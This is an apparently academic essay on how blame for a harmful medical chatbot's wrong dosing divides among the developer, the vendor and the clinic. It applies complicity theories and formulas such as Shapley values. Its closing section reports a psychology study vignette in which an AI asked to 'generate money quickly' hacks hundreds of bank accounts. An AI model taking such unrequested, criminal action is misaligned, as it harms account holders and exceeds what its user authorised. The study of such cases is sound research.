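Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, hold that knowingly contributing to a wrong somebody else commits is enough for complicity, even without a shared project. They distinguish contributors from co-principals, who cooperate in the wrong. Co-principals' own acts make up part of the wrong, and each bears full responsibility for it. In *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a summary of the book, a researcher who improves a facial recognition algorithm contributes to its later misuse, while consultants who customise and install a biometric database so that an oppressive regime can track innocent people are co-principals.

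The summary gives their formula for the blame that a contributor deserves:

CB = (RF × BF × CF) + (RF × SP)

- BF, the badness factor, is how bad the other party's wrong is.
- RF, the responsibility factor, covers how voluntary the contribution was, and whether the contributor knew that it was contributing and that the act was wrong.
- CF, the contribution factor, covers how essential the contribution was, how close it came to the harm, whether the contributor could undo it, and its part in the planning.
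- SP is how far the contributor shared the wrongdoer's purpose.

A contributor also meets the knowledge conditions if it "could and should have known". If it had no choice, or no possible way of finding out, RF is zero and so is the blame. A contribution is more essential if it would have been necessary in a larger share of the likely ways the wrong could have happened. A contributor that shares none of the wrongdoer's aims can still be to blame, because the first half of the formula does not depend on purpose. The second half leaves out how bad the wrong was, which seems a mistake unless the measure of shared purpose already accounts for it. The formula is more useful as a list of questions to ask than as a way to calculate blame.

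The most obvious wrong in the dosage case is the clinic's launch of a medical chatbot whose answers nobody would check. The launch exposed patients to serious injury, though it was much less bad than intending to injure them.

The developer acted voluntarily, knew about the fault, and could foresee that some firm would use the model to advise patients. Its contribution looks essential because the chatbot ran on its model, but less so if the clinic could readily have bought a rival's model with the same fault. The developer was the firm furthest from the harm, and its report gave the others a chance to prevent it. Its complicity is probably modest, unless it could have fixed the fault easily.

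The vendor was closer to the harm and had the report. It did not know that the clinic had no nurse, but because it was selling a model with a known dosing fault, it should have asked what the clinic was building. Until the day of the accident, it could have undone its contribution by sending out the report or changing the default. It is therefore more complicit than the developer. Shared purpose does not add to the vendor's blame if it only wanted the sale, but it would if the vendor had advertised the chatbot as a way to manage without nurses.

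The clinic is the principal here, so the formula does not measure its blame. Lepora and Goodin separate the badness of a wrong from the blame its principal deserves. In one of their examples, Jim shoots a woman because Sam has threatened to kill Jim's wife. Jim's act is worse than Sam's, but Sam is more to blame because Jim acted under duress. Likewise, an excuse for the clinic would not reduce the vendor's blame. If the clinic acted reasonably and did no wrong, the vendor has nobody else's wrong to be complicit in. The main wrong was then the vendor's own, because it sold the product without disclosing a known danger.

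This kind of complicity is only a provisional ground for blame. Stanbury, Kerridge and colleagues (2024), in *Do Doctors Have a Responsibility to Challenge the Distorting Influence of Commerce*, apply Lepora and Goodin's account to a doctor at a fertility clinic. The clinic advertises unproven extra treatments, and its board presses doctors to use them routinely. The doctor is complicit because the clinic cannot provide most of these treatments without doctors. Whether she is to blame overall depends on how she responds. She might challenge the policy, reduce her part in it, or openly explain and justify what she does while raising her concerns. A developer that discovered its vendors were not passing on its safety reports would be in a similar position, and could respond by publishing the reports where every deployer would find them.

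### Judging each firm by its own contribution

The law usually treats accomplices as guilty of the crime they helped with. In *Against Accomplice Liability*, Kaiserman (2021) argues that the law should abandon this practice. The central example is a trader who sells a gun to a man she knows is planning a murder. A court can convict her of murder even though she does not want the victim to die.

Kaiserman has three complaints about the law on accomplices. First, it takes too little account of how much the accomplice did. Courts have held that someone who holds a thief's baby while he empties a till is guilty of theft. Second, the accomplice's guilt depends on the principal's. If one person hands another a loaded gun, says it contains blanks and encourages him to fire it at someone to frighten her, the man who fires commits no murder. The person who lied therefore can't be an accomplice to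 murder, despite obviously being more to blame. Third, the law convicts people of crimes that somebody else committed, which Kaiserman thinks is wrong.

Kaiserman would instead judge each party by what it contributed to the harm. A contribution is roughly a cause under the NESS test. People who freely and culpably contribute are partially responsible. They are fully responsible if their act was enough by itself to produce the harm, and more than one person can be fully responsible for the same harm. Kaiserman also proposes using probabilities to measure the size of a contribution.

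On this account, the vendor and the clinic both contributed to the missing warning, and neither has to be the other's accomplice. The vendor's silence also resembles the lie about the gun with "blanks". A vendor that lets a customer believe a product is safe can be to blame for what follows even if the customer is innocent. But a vendor that merely failed to read its own files is much less to blame than the person who lied about the gun.

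Kaiserman discusses an American case from 1894, *State v. Tally*, in which four brothers rode to the next town to kill a man. Somebody was about to warn him by telegram, but Tally ordered the telegraph operator not to send it, and the brothers shot the man dead. The prosecution could not prove that the telegram would have saved him, but the court convicted Tally because he had deprived the man of a chance to live. Kaiserman agrees that Tally contributed to the death, since the brothers' determination alone may not have made it certain.

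Nobody knows whether the clinic would have acted on the developer's report. By Kaiserman's reasoning, the vendor's silence contributed to the harm if the report would have given the patient a real chance of avoiding it, even if the harm might still have happened, but not if the clinic would certainly have ignored the report. The vendor is less culpable than Tally, who intended to stop the warning, because the vendor may not have intended this, but both withheld information that might have protected someone.

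A weakness of the account is that what counts as "enough" depends on which facts one treats as background. Leaving the filter off may look enough by itself to leave patients unwarned if everyone takes the model's errors for granted, and so may dropping the nurse if everyone takes unfiltered models for granted. Kaiserman recognises that somebody has to choose the background, and two firms in a dispute will choose differently.

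### Higher standards for people in groups

Even when judged only by its own contribution, the vendor seems more to blame than anyone who works there. In 2021 the legal theorist Erin Miller argued that individual responsibility can resolve most cases like this, because people who act in groups owe others more care than people who act alone.

Miller describes a dozen pilots who bomb a town containing a military stronghold during a just war. The planners intended the least damage that would achieve their aims. Because of a typing error, each plane carries a full load of bombs instead of a third of a load, and the officer who should have checked the order has fallen ill. Standing orders require pilots to drop everything they carry, with harsh punishments for disobedience. Fog hides the damage, and enemy jamming prevents the pilots from checking their orders by radio. They destroy the town and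 kill thousands of civilians. Perhaps only the typist was careless, and a typing error seems far too small a fault for so many deaths.

Miller rejects putting the missing blame on the air force, as many philosophers would, even if an air force can be an agent. A group cannot feel moral pressure independently of its members, so one of them has to start any reform, and each may leave it to the others. She also thinks that blame for the group must eventually pass to its members, which will be unfair to some of them. She imagines an engineer at a car maker who votes against an unsafe ignition switch, keeps raising the danger with her superiors, writes to the board and publishes her concerns online. The company demotes her, and six drivers die. The engineer does not deserve a share of the company's blame just for working there. Making members' shares light enough to be fair to everyone would put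 little pressure on anyone to act.

The argument from unfairness is open to the same reply as den Hartogh's, that blaming a company need not mean blaming everyone in it. The argument about pressure is better, although a complaint against a company also pressures its managers.

Miller's alternative starts from the fact that groups increase both the good and the harm a person can do. A driver buying one replacement part can ignore a one-in-a-million chance that it will fail dangerously, but a manufacturer buying a million of them cannot, because at least one will probably fail. Likewise, if one employee chooses the vendor's default setting for thousands of customers, that employee has to investigate more carefully than a clinic choosing a setting for itself.

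People with enough knowledge and authority to change a group's rules have a further duty, which Miller calls caretaker responsibility. She compares groups to young children, who cannot exercise full moral care by themselves and need someone to train and restrain them. At the car maker, the safety procedure relied on three engineers, a majority vote and a joint report that left out dissenting opinions. The people who set up this procedure or knowingly kept it going failed as caretakers. In the pilots' case, a caretaker who let so much depend on one officer's check might be to blame even if the pilots are not.

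The vendor's past managers each have a good excuse, by ordinary standards, for the changes that separated its two teams. But under Miller's stricter standard, a manager whose firm supplied thousands of services should have asked whether safety reports still reached the people who needed them. That accounts for much of the blame that the vendor's staff seemed to escape. It may not account for all of it, because caretakers have to do only what can reasonably be expected of them, and some gaps between departments are very hard to foresee. The standard rises as an industry learns. Miller says that after one airline has had an unforeseen accident, a second crash from the same cause probably means that someone was careless.

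A supply chain has no caretaker in this sense, because nobody sets rules for all the firms. The vendor's managers come closest, since they write the clinic's terms, choose the defaults and receive the developer's reports, but they cannot make the clinic employ a nurse. The developer's managers decide when to release a model and on what conditions. Singhal notes that the European Union's AI Act requires providers of some general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks during development, sale and use. This requirement gives the developer part of a caretaker's job, though it is unlikely to cover staffing at a single clinic.

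When a group has no caretaker, Miller thinks the lack of anyone to oversee it can itself be somebody's fault. She also thinks people outside any organisation can have a duty to try to organise. If sunbathers could save a drowning swimmer by forming a human chain, each should try to get one started. For the three firms, this duty is much the same as Held's duty to organise, except that it falls on individual managers, especially the vendor's.

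### Taking responsibility without being at fault

In *Mind the Gap*, Goetze (2022) argues that the people who build AI systems should sometimes take responsibility for harm even if none of them is to blame. When a child angrily pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap at dinner, people expect the parents to apologise and help clean up. They would think it odd if the parents only scolded the child, as a stranger at the next table might.

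Goetze explains this by "moral entanglement", which exists when it is unclear where one agent's conduct ends and another's begins. Parents are entangled with their child in this way, because they have shaped the child, who also acts independently. Engineers choose an AI system's training data, set its goals and decide when training is finished, so its behaviour partly reflects their choices even when they could not have predicted it. Goetze thinks they should therefore take on some of the duties that a person at fault would have. These might include apologising, helping to arrange compensation, explaining what happened, and changing the system. On this view, engineers have an obligation to do such things if the entanglement is strong, but only a reason to do them if it is weak.

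One objection is that taking responsibility in this way is not the same as being to blame. If a careful engineer apologises to the patient, the patient still does not know who, if anyone, did wrong. Goetze accepts this, since the aim is to say what makers should do when nobody deserves blame. There is also a practical danger that a careless firm can make the same apology as an unlucky one, and may prefer to talk about "taking responsibility" rather than admit fault.

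Goetze also thinks an entanglement is stronger when the connection is more important to a person's identity. That works reasonably well for parents, but it would be strange if an engineer who cares little about the job were obliged to do less after an accident than a devoted colleague.

Goetze's view would be most useful if the developer had tested the model thoroughly and found no fault. Its engineers would then be blameless but would still have good reason to help explain and correct the error. In the dosage case, the developer's tests found the fault, so an apology from its engineers would not settle whether the developer should have released the model.

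### "We disclosed it"

The developer can point out that its documentation reported the wrong doses, but if anything this proves that it knew of the danger. Disclosure reduces blame by giving someone else a chance to prevent the harm, so its value depends on whether the warning could reach people able to act on it. The developer would have a strong excuse if it gave the vendor clear notice, with a contractual duty to pass it on, and the vendor suppressed it. A sentence deep in a technical report would be a weak excuse, especially if the developer knew that vendors seldom forwarded such reports.

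Some faults also need more than a warning. *Operational Agency* (2026), a paper on tracing fault for harm from AI, contrasts a developer with robust safeguards with one that knows its safeguards will fail in predictable conditions. In the second case, a user can make a harmless request and, through no fault of their own, trigger a harmful result. The patient was such a user and had received no warning. If the developer could reasonably have fixed the fault, disclosing it does very little to excuse the developer. If it could not, and the model was valuable for other purposes, a prominent warning may have been most of what it was obliged to provide.

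A clinic might use the same excuse if it had told patients that the chatbot "can make mistakes". The warning would reduce the clinic's blame only slightly, because patients cannot tell which of the chatbot's doses are wrong.

### "The customer broke our terms"

Suppose the vendor's terms required a qualified person to review all medical answers. The vendor could then argue that the clinic's breach of those terms, a free choice by another firm, broke the chain of causation between the vendor's conduct and the harm.

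For Kaiserman, a later choice breaks the chain of causation if the earlier act left the second party a reasonable alternative. A broken chain means only that the earlier act did not cause the harm by itself. Iago's lies clearly contribute to Desdemona's death, but whether they cause it by themselves depends on whether Othello could reasonably have done anything else. A customer's breach can therefore show that the supplier did not cause the harm alone, though the supplier may still have contributed to it.

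The supplier's excuse is strongest when the customer removed a protection the supplier had provided. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) argues that if a firm strips the safety guardrails from a model it accesses through an API, liability should shift from the developer to the firms and users downstream. Similarly, blame would plausibly shift from the vendor to the clinic if the vendor had shipped the filter switched on and the clinic had turned it off.

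In the dosage case, the vendor shipped its product with the tool for finding doubtful answers turned off, yet required customers to have someone review every answer. Following that rule without the tool takes a lot of work, so the vendor could easily foresee that customers would break it. This weakens the vendor's excuse that the customer broke the rule, and the excuse is weaker still if the vendor knew that customers often ignored the rule and went on selling to them. The breach must also be connected to the harm. A clinic that broke a rule about storing data may deserve criticism, but that breach does not explain why its patient got the wrong dose.

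### "We only followed the documentation"

The clinic might reply that it followed all the instructions in the vendor's documentation, which never mentioned doses. Whether this excuses the clinic depends on why it did not know. Stanbury and colleagues separate wilful ignorance, where someone could and arguably should have known, from cases in which others withheld the information. A fertility doctor who never checks whether a treatment works is wilfully ignorant. If the manufacturer hid the treatment's bad results, the doctor has a much better excuse.

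Lepora and Goodin's standard leads to a similar conclusion. Under it, a firm should have known something if finding it out was possible and worth the time and effort. If the developer's report was public and easy to find, a clinic about to offer medical advice should probably have looked for it. If only the vendor had a copy and the vendor's documentation appeared complete, the clinic has a good excuse for not knowing about this fault. The excuse is weaker if the vendor wrote the documentation for general customer service and the clinic used the model for medicine without asking whether that was safe.

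The vendor could offer the same excuse if it had followed the developer's instructions exactly, but the excuse would be weak because the documentation included the report.

Following instructions also excuses a firm only for what the instructions covered. The clinic knew without the vendor's help that a wrong dose can injure a patient and that it no longer had a nurse to catch dosing errors.

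## Dividing blame among several parties

Dividing blame among firms by percentage relies on the doubtful assumption that a harm comes with a fixed amount of blame, so that one firm can deserve more only if another deserves less. On that assumption, if the vendor deserves 50% and the clinic 30%, the developer must deserve the other 20%. The formulas that turn a firm's part in a harm into a number also have problems.

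### Whether there is a fixed total

Kaiserman, whose account judges each party by its own contribution, calls the assumption of a fixed total the "pie fallacy". The philosopher Michael Zimmerman drew attention to the same mistake in 1985. Kaiserman's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. How far someone is responsible for an outcome depends on how much their act contributed to it, how freely they acted, and how well they could have foreseen it.
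2. These are all facts about that person, the outcome and the connection between them.
3. So nobody's responsibility falls merely because somebody else is responsible too.

Suppose an assassin shoots a man, and an equally deadly bullet from a second assassin, unknown to the first, strikes at the same moment. The first assassin has done exactly what he would have done alone, and his bullet was still enough to kill, so it would be strange if the second shot halved his responsibility. Kaiserman concludes that both are fully responsible, so their responsibility adds up to twice what a lone assassin would bear.

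Now suppose the man is so hardy that it takes both bullets to kill him. Zimmerman thought each assassin would still be as responsible as a lone killer. Every fatal shooting depends on other conditions, such as the victim not wearing a bulletproof vest, and he saw the other bullet as one more of these. Kaiserman replies that when people judge responsibility, they treat normal circumstances as background and a second bullet as a cause. Each shot is then only part of the cause, so each assassin is only partly responsible. The first assassin's degree of responsibility doesn't depend on the other's guilt. If the other gun had gone off by itself on a shelf, the first assassin would be responsible to the same degree, and nobody would be responsible for the rest.

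In a similar example, someone lights the fuse of a bomb outside an enemy's house, the fuse fizzles out, and a passer-by who also hates the victim relights it. The bomber seems less responsible for the death than if the fuse had kept burning, and the reduction seems just as large if lightning relights the fuse instead. Since lightning cannot take over responsibility, a transfer of responsibility to the passer-by does not seem to explain the reduction. Kaiserman's explanation is that lighting the fuse was not enough by itself to cause the death. On this view, the vendor can reduce its blame only by showing that its own lapse contributed less than it seemed to, not by proving that the clinic was careless too.

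The best defence of a fixed total of blame is that the patient suffered one injury, which the three firms together could have prevented, so together they seem to have one injury to answer for. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019) takes this approach, giving a group a degree of blameworthiness and then dividing it among the members. A fixed total also fits a common reaction to a case in Bernstein's *Causal Proportions and Moral Responsibility*, in which a hundred assassins all press buttons, any one of which would launch a fatal missile. Many people feel that the number of assassins makes each one less responsible.

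This defence works for compensation. *Responsibility based allocation of cartel damages* (2023) divides what the members of a cartel owe their victims, and those shares have to add up to the sum owed. Blame has no fixed total, because a patient who fully blames two firms is not paid twice. If it did, a murderer could reduce his guilt by recruiting ninety-nine others to press buttons as well. The reaction to the hundred assassins may instead come from the fact that none of them could have saved the victim by holding back.

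If there is no fixed total of blame to divide, a responsibility shortfall can only mean that the firms' conduct was less blameworthy than people expected given the size of the harm, not that some of the blame was left unassigned.

### Whether causation comes in proportions

One could give up the idea that blame has a fixed total and still rank the firms by how much each contributed. This ranking relies on what Bernstein calls Proportionality, the principle that, other things being equal, people are responsible for an outcome in proportion to their causal contribution to it. The principle is attractive, but Bernstein doubts that any leading theory of causation can provide these proportions.

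How much each of the two assassins contributes depends on what it means to cause a death. If it means producing the death, each contributes more when one bullet is enough, because each has then done everything needed to kill the victim. If it means making a difference to whether the victim dies, each contributes more when the killing takes both bullets, because either could then have saved the victim by not firing. Bernstein supports the second reading with an example in which five soldiers must all press their buttons to launch a weapon at a group of children, and one soldier saves the children by refusing. But Bernstein does not choose between the two readings and concludes that the notion of causal contribution is indeterminate.

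The same question arises for the vendor and the clinic, because each one's lapse passes the NESS test but fails the "but for" test.

A more precise theory of causation does not help much in dividing blame. Some theories treat causation as a transfer of energy, but a soldier who dances on her launch button transfers more energy than one who presses it normally and is no more responsible for the launch. The simple "but for" test has no degrees, since an outcome either depends on an act or does not. David Lewis's influence theory does have degrees, because it measures influence by how much small changes to a cause would alter the effect. Bernstein's counterexample is a scientist who hoists a weapon onto a launch pad for a test, and a politician who then gets into the control system and launches it. Moving the weapon slightly would alter the details of the launch more than pressing the button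 a second earlier, yet the politician seems the greater contributor. Formal causal models can give better answers, but according to Bernstein this is largely because their builders put their moral expectations into them.

Blame for omissions is even harder to divide, and most of the lapses in the dosage case are omissions. Bernstein gives the example of Joe, who has no cash and whose rent is $800. Two friends owe him $300 each and two owe him $500 each, but none of them pays, and Joe becomes homeless. The friends who owed $500 seem more responsible, but no energy passes from a person who does nothing, and the "but for" test treats all four alike.

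Proportionality also makes responsibility partly a matter of luck. If two of Joe's friends had paid enough between them, the other two would not have been responsible for any homelessness. Likewise, the vendor did not control whether the clinic kept its nurse, but that decision affects how much difference the filter could have made.

### How close each firm came to being decisive

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, offer a formula based on making a difference. A party's degree of responsibility for an outcome is 0 if its act was not a cause of the outcome. Otherwise it is

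1/(k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the party's act became decisive. If a candidate wins an election by 6 votes to 5, every supporter was decisive, so k is 0 and each scores 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other people would have to switch sides before one supporter's vote mattered, so k is 5 and each scores 1/6.

In the dosage case, the harm occurs if the model has the flaw and either the filter is off or the nurse is gone. This assumes that a flag from the filter and a nurse to read it would together have protected the patient. The scores are then:

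- **Developer.** Without the flaw, the patient would have been safe even with the filter off and the nurse gone. Nothing else has to change, so k = 0 and the score is 1/(0 + 1) = 1.
- **Vendor.** With the nurse gone, switching on the filter would have achieved nothing. If the clinic had kept the nurse, the filter would have decided the outcome. That is one change, so k = 1 and the score is 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2.
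- **Clinic.** Keeping the nurse would have achieved nothing with the filter off, but would have decided the outcome with the filter on. Again k = 1, and the score is 1/2.

The scores add up to 2. This is not an error, because the formula calculates each score separately and does not divide a fixed total among the firms.

Halpern's later *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) calls this "admittedly a naive definition" and considers alternatives. One is 1/2ᵏ, which falls faster as k grows but gives the same scores here. Another lets the person building the model weight some factors more than others, which raises the question of where the weights come from.

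A more serious problem is that the vendor's score depends on the clinic's conduct. If the clinic had kept its nurse, the vendor would have been decisive and scored 1, but its score is halved because the clinic was careless too. Kaiserman accuses Chockler and Halpern of committing the pie fallacy, and points out that their formula reverses the verdict on the assassins, since each scores 1/2 when either bullet would kill and 1 when both are needed.

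That accusation is only partly fair, since the scores have no fixed total. Chockler and Halpern also admit that "degree of criticality" might be a better name for what they measure, and that their definitions leave out intentions and alternative actions, both of which seem necessary for moral questions. A score of 1/2 measures how close the vendor came to deciding the outcome, not how badly the vendor behaved.

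The developer's score of 1 needs the same caution, because it assumes that the developer should have changed the flaw. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* compares this kind of assumption to asking whether oxygen is a cause of a forest fire. Most people treat oxygen as background and look for the person who dropped a match. If the developer could not reasonably have fixed the flaw, and released a useful model with a clear warning, one might treat the flaw as background too. The developer would then drop out of the calculation, and the other two would still score 1/2.

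### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley proposed a method in 1953 for dividing the gains from cooperation among the people who produced them. It can also divide a harm. Imagine the lapses happening one at a time, and assign the whole harm to whichever lapse completes the conditions for it. Then do the same for every possible order and take the average. With three firms there are six orders:

| Order of lapses | Lapse that completes the harm |
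|---|---|
| developer, vendor, clinic | vendor |
| developer, clinic, vendor | clinic |
| vendor, developer, clinic | developer |
| vendor, clinic, developer | developer |
| clinic, developer, vendor | developer |
| clinic, vendor, developer | developer |

In the first order, the flaw does no harm until the vendor leaves the filter off, and the clinic's lapse then adds no further harm. In the fourth, the missing filter and the missing nurse do no harm until the flawed model is added. The developer's flaw triggers the harm in four of the six orders, and the other two firms' lapses trigger it in one each, so the shares are 4/6 = 2/3 for the developer and 1/6 each for the vendor and the clinic.

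These shares must sum to 1, because exactly one lapse completes the harm in every order. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* calls this property Efficiency. It cites Young's 1985 proof that the Shapley value is the only method that satisfies Efficiency and two other conditions. Symmetry requires equal shares for parties in equivalent positions, and Strong Monotonicity requires a larger share for a party that contributes more to the blame of every group it could join. The proof is a good reason to use the Shapley value to divide a fixed total. But anyone who agrees with Kaiserman will reject Efficiency as a condition on blame, so the proof gives them no reason to use the Shapley value for blame.

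Because the total blame is fixed, one party's share can change because of what another party does. If the clinic keeps its nurse, the harm requires only the flaw and the missing filter, and the developer and the vendor get 1/2 each. When the clinic drops the nurse, the vendor's share falls from 1/2 to 1/6 and the developer's rises from 1/2 to 2/3, even though the developer has done nothing different. It is hard to believe that the developer deserves more blame because a clinic it had never heard of cut a nursing job.

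The three approaches also disagree about the assassins:

| | Kaiserman | 1/(k + 1) | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One assassin | full | 1 | 1 |
| Two, and either bullet is enough | full for each | 1/2 each | 1/2 each |
| Two, and it takes both bullets | partial for each | 1 each | 1/2 each |

The Shapley value assigns each of two shooters half the blame whether it takes one bullet or two to kill the victim, because it always divides the total equally between two people in equivalent positions.

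It does better with Joe's rent. Suppose the four friends pay in a random order. Each friend who owes $500 brings the total up to the rent in 1/3 of the orders, and each who owes $300 does so in 1/6. These fractions are their shares of responsibility, and they match Bernstein's judgment that the larger debtors are more responsible. Chockler and Halpern's unweighted formula gives each friend 1/2, because each would become decisive if the right one of the others paid. But we know how many dollars each of Joe's friends owes, and we have no similar measure of how much of a safeguard a nurse is compared with a filter.

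Some methods drop the fixed total but keep much of the Shapley value's approach. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2021) describes one called average participation. For every possible set of parties, it takes the improvement the set could have achieved by acting well, splits it equally among the members who could matter, and averages the results. The three firms form seven such sets. The developer could have prevented the harm alone, with either of the others, or with both, so its share is (1 + 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/3)/7 = 1/3. The vendor could have prevented it with the developer, with the clinic, or with both, so its share is (1/2 + 1/2 + 1/3)/7 = 4/21. The clinic's share is the same. The total is 5/7 because five of the seven sets could have prevented the harm.

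The shares can depend as much on which facts are included as on which formula is used. The calculations so far omit the vendor's silence about the developer's report. Suppose the clinic would have kept its nurse and asked for the filter if it had seen the report. The harm then required the vendor's silence as well as the flaw. If each firm is treated as one party that commits either all its lapses or none, the Shapley shares become 1/2 for the developer, 1/2 for the vendor and 0 for the clinic. The clinic's share is 0 because the flaw and the vendor's two lapses were enough to cause the harm. If the clinic would have ignored the report, the shares return to 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. In both cases, the clinic seems to deserve some blame for running a medical chatbot that nobody checked.

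None of these calculations accounts for how much each firm was at fault. Ferey and Dehez's *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value* uses the ordinary Shapley value to assess each wrongdoer's "causal" contribution. Their *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* (2016) adds weights, so that a division based on causation can be followed by one that reflects responsibility. Someone still has to judge how blameworthy each firm was before choosing the weights.

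### Adding what the vendor believed

Chockler and Halpern separately define a party's degree of blame as the average of its degree of responsibility over all the situations it thought possible before it acted, with more weight for the likelier ones. In their example, a firing squad has ten marksmen, only one of whom has a live bullet, and none of them knows who. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the prisoner's death, and the others have 0. But if each marksman thinks the live bullet is equally likely to be in any of the rifles, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

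Suppose that the vendor, when it left the filter off, gave the flaw a probability of 10% and the nurse's presence a probability of 80%, and thought the two unrelated. Its degree of blame is then 0.09:

| Situation | Probability | Vendor's degree of responsibility | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw, nurse present | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 | 1 | 0.08 |
| Flaw, nurse gone | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | 1/2 | 0.01 |
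| No flaw | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

If the vendor had read the developer's documentation, it would have been certain of the flaw, and its score would have been 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 1/2 = 0.9. Not reading it cut the vendor's score to a tenth of that, so a firm that wants a low score has a reason to avoid reading documentation.

Chockler and Halpern recognize this difficulty and describe a doctor who gives a patient a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. The patient dies. The doctor's degree of blame is 0 if it is calculated from what the doctor believed. But a lawyer could argue that the danger was well documented and that the doctor should have known of it and checked the patient's blood pressure. If the calculation uses the beliefs the doctor ought to have had, the degree of blame is high. Calculated this way, the vendor's degree of blame is 0.9, because the report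 was in its own files.

With this repair, a firm can no longer reduce its blame by staying ignorant, but the formula does not specify what the firm ought to have known. Anyone applying it must first settle the old dispute about whether blame requires actual awareness or only reasonable foresight.

The score also gives an odd result if the vendor ought to have asked about the nurse. A vendor that knew of the flaw and knew the nurse had gone would score only 1/2, because it would know that switching on the filter could not help by itself. A vendor can therefore lower its score by expecting the worst of its customers. This problem comes from examining only the decision about the filter, when a vendor that knew both facts could also have refused to supply the chatbot. If the clinic could not have bought a similar model elsewhere, the sale was decisive, and the vendor scores 1 for making it.

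The developer's release of the flawed model was decisive whenever at least one safeguard was missing, so the developer's degree of blame is the probability it gave to at least one being missing. If it thought there were independent 80% chances that the filter would be on and that a nurse would be present, it gave a 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% chance to both being in place. Its degree of blame is therefore 0.36, far below its degree of responsibility of 1. That seems fair if the developer had good grounds for trusting the safeguards, but not if it had never asked how vendors shipped them.

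### A theorem about full allocation

A recent mathematical result seems to show that blame sometimes cannot be divided properly at all. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, consider groups of people and AI agents who influence one another's actions. They ask whether there is a way to give each member a share of responsibility for every type of outcome that satisfies four axioms:

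- **Attributability:** only members whose actions affect an outcome bear responsibility for it.
- **Foreseeability Bound:** no member's share exceeds the probability with which that member could have foreseen the outcome.
- **Non-Vacuity:** at least one member's share reaches some fixed minimum.
- **Completeness:** the shares add up to exactly 1.

Their Accountability Incompleteness Theorem states that no division satisfies all four if the group meets two conditions. First, the group has a feedback loop that includes at least one person and one AI agent. For example, a diagnostic model informs a treatment model, a doctor reviews the treatment model's advice, and the doctor's updates go back to the diagnostic model. Second, every AI agent in such a loop is highly autonomous. Tibebu and Shemtaga measure autonomy by multiplying two numbers between 0 and 1: how often the agent acts outside what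 its supervisor would approve, and how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's.

Let A be the lowest autonomy score among these AI agents, and n the number of members in the smallest loop. The proof then goes as follows:

1. Some outcomes depend only on the members of the loop, so by Attributability only they can bear responsibility for them.
2. No member can foresee such an outcome with a probability above 1 − A, because part of what the AI agents do is unpredictable to the others.
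3. By the Foreseeability Bound, no member's share can exceed 1 − A, so the shares add up to at most n(1 − A).
4. Completeness requires them to add up to 1.
5. This is impossible if n(1 − A) is less than 1, which is the case whenever A is greater than 1 − 1/n.

For a loop of three, the threshold is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. In Tibebu and Shemtaga's hospital example, the lowest autonomy score is 0.175, so the shares can total up to 3 × 0.825 = 2.475, which is more than the required 1. In an example with trading agents, the score is 0.621 and the maximum total is 1.137. If the agents' autonomy rises to 0.7, the maximum falls to 0.9, and a tenth of the responsibility cannot be assigned.

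Tibebu and Shemtaga also simulated 3,000 random groups. The unallocated part was zero in every group below the threshold and positive in every group above it that had a mixed loop. But they calculated that part from the theorem's own formula, so the experiment could only confirm that the model was internally consistent. They say it does not test whether the model describes real systems.

The proof doesn't use Non-Vacuity, but it depends on Completeness. In the trading example with an autonomy of 0.7, suppose each of the three members can foresee the outcome with the maximum probability of 0.3. If the fixed minimum is no higher than 0.3, giving each member a share of 0.3 satisfies every axiom except Completeness, which fails because the shares add up to only 0.9. Someone who thinks blame has no fixed total wouldn't consider this a flaw.

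Tibebu and Shemtaga reply that requiring a smaller total only moves the threshold. If the shares must add up to at least γ, the threshold becomes 1 − γ/n, which is about 0.83 for a loop of three and a required total of one half. This is correct, but it still assumes that some minimum total is necessary. Without one, the obstacle disappears, and they accept that leaving part of the responsibility unallocated is one way to avoid it.

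Their reasons for Completeness do not strongly support it as a claim about blame. One is that the law finds a defendant for every harm it lets people sue over, but this concerns liability, not blame. They also appeal to joint and several liability, under which an injured person can recover the whole loss from any one of several wrongdoers. A rule that makes each wrongdoer liable for the whole loss hardly suggests that their shares must add up to 1. Finally, they say the NESS test divides causal responsibility completely into individual shares, but the test only identifies causes and does not measure them.

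Completeness is even more demanding than it looks, because the theorem lets AI agents take shares of responsibility. If only people can deserve blame, and the loop contains one person, that person's share can be at most 1 − A, so the shares would add up to less than 1 whenever autonomy is above zero. Since Completeness would fail so easily, it is probably not a condition that blame has to meet.

The Foreseeability Bound is doubtful as well. Someone who knowingly exposes a stranger to a one-in-ten chance of death, for no good reason, may deserve severe blame if the stranger dies. A cap of 0.1 on that person's responsibility reflects the size of the risk but not how wrong it was to take it. Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame has the same weakness, since a low probability always produces a low score.

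Even if all four axioms held, the theorem would not apply to the dosage case. The patient and the chatbot formed a loop of two, because each message affected the next, and the threshold for such a loop is an autonomy score of 1/2. But if the clinic would have approved nineteen out of twenty of the chatbot's answers, the chatbot's score cannot exceed 0.05. The harm also depended on the firms outside the conversation that trained the model, left the filter off and cut the nurse's post, so all three can bear responsibility under Attributability.

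## How people judge blame in experiments

To study how people judge blame, psychologists give them a short invented story about a harm and ask how far each party caused it or deserves blame for it. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five such experiments, one of which included the firm that developed the AI among the parties to be judged.

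### An AI that hacks a bank

Carro and Lagnado recruited people in Britain and the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. In the basic story, a user called Henry Brown asks a widely used AI to "generate money quickly". The AI hacks hundreds of bank accounts, though he never mentioned a crime. Participants rated Brown and the AI from 0 to 100 on how far each caused the loss, how much each was to blame, and how well each could have foreseen it. The ratings were separate, so a participant could give both 100.

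On average, the 50 participants in the first study rated the AI higher than Brown for causality (80.4 against 42.2), blame (78.4 against 45.0) and foreseeability (67.9 against 38.1).

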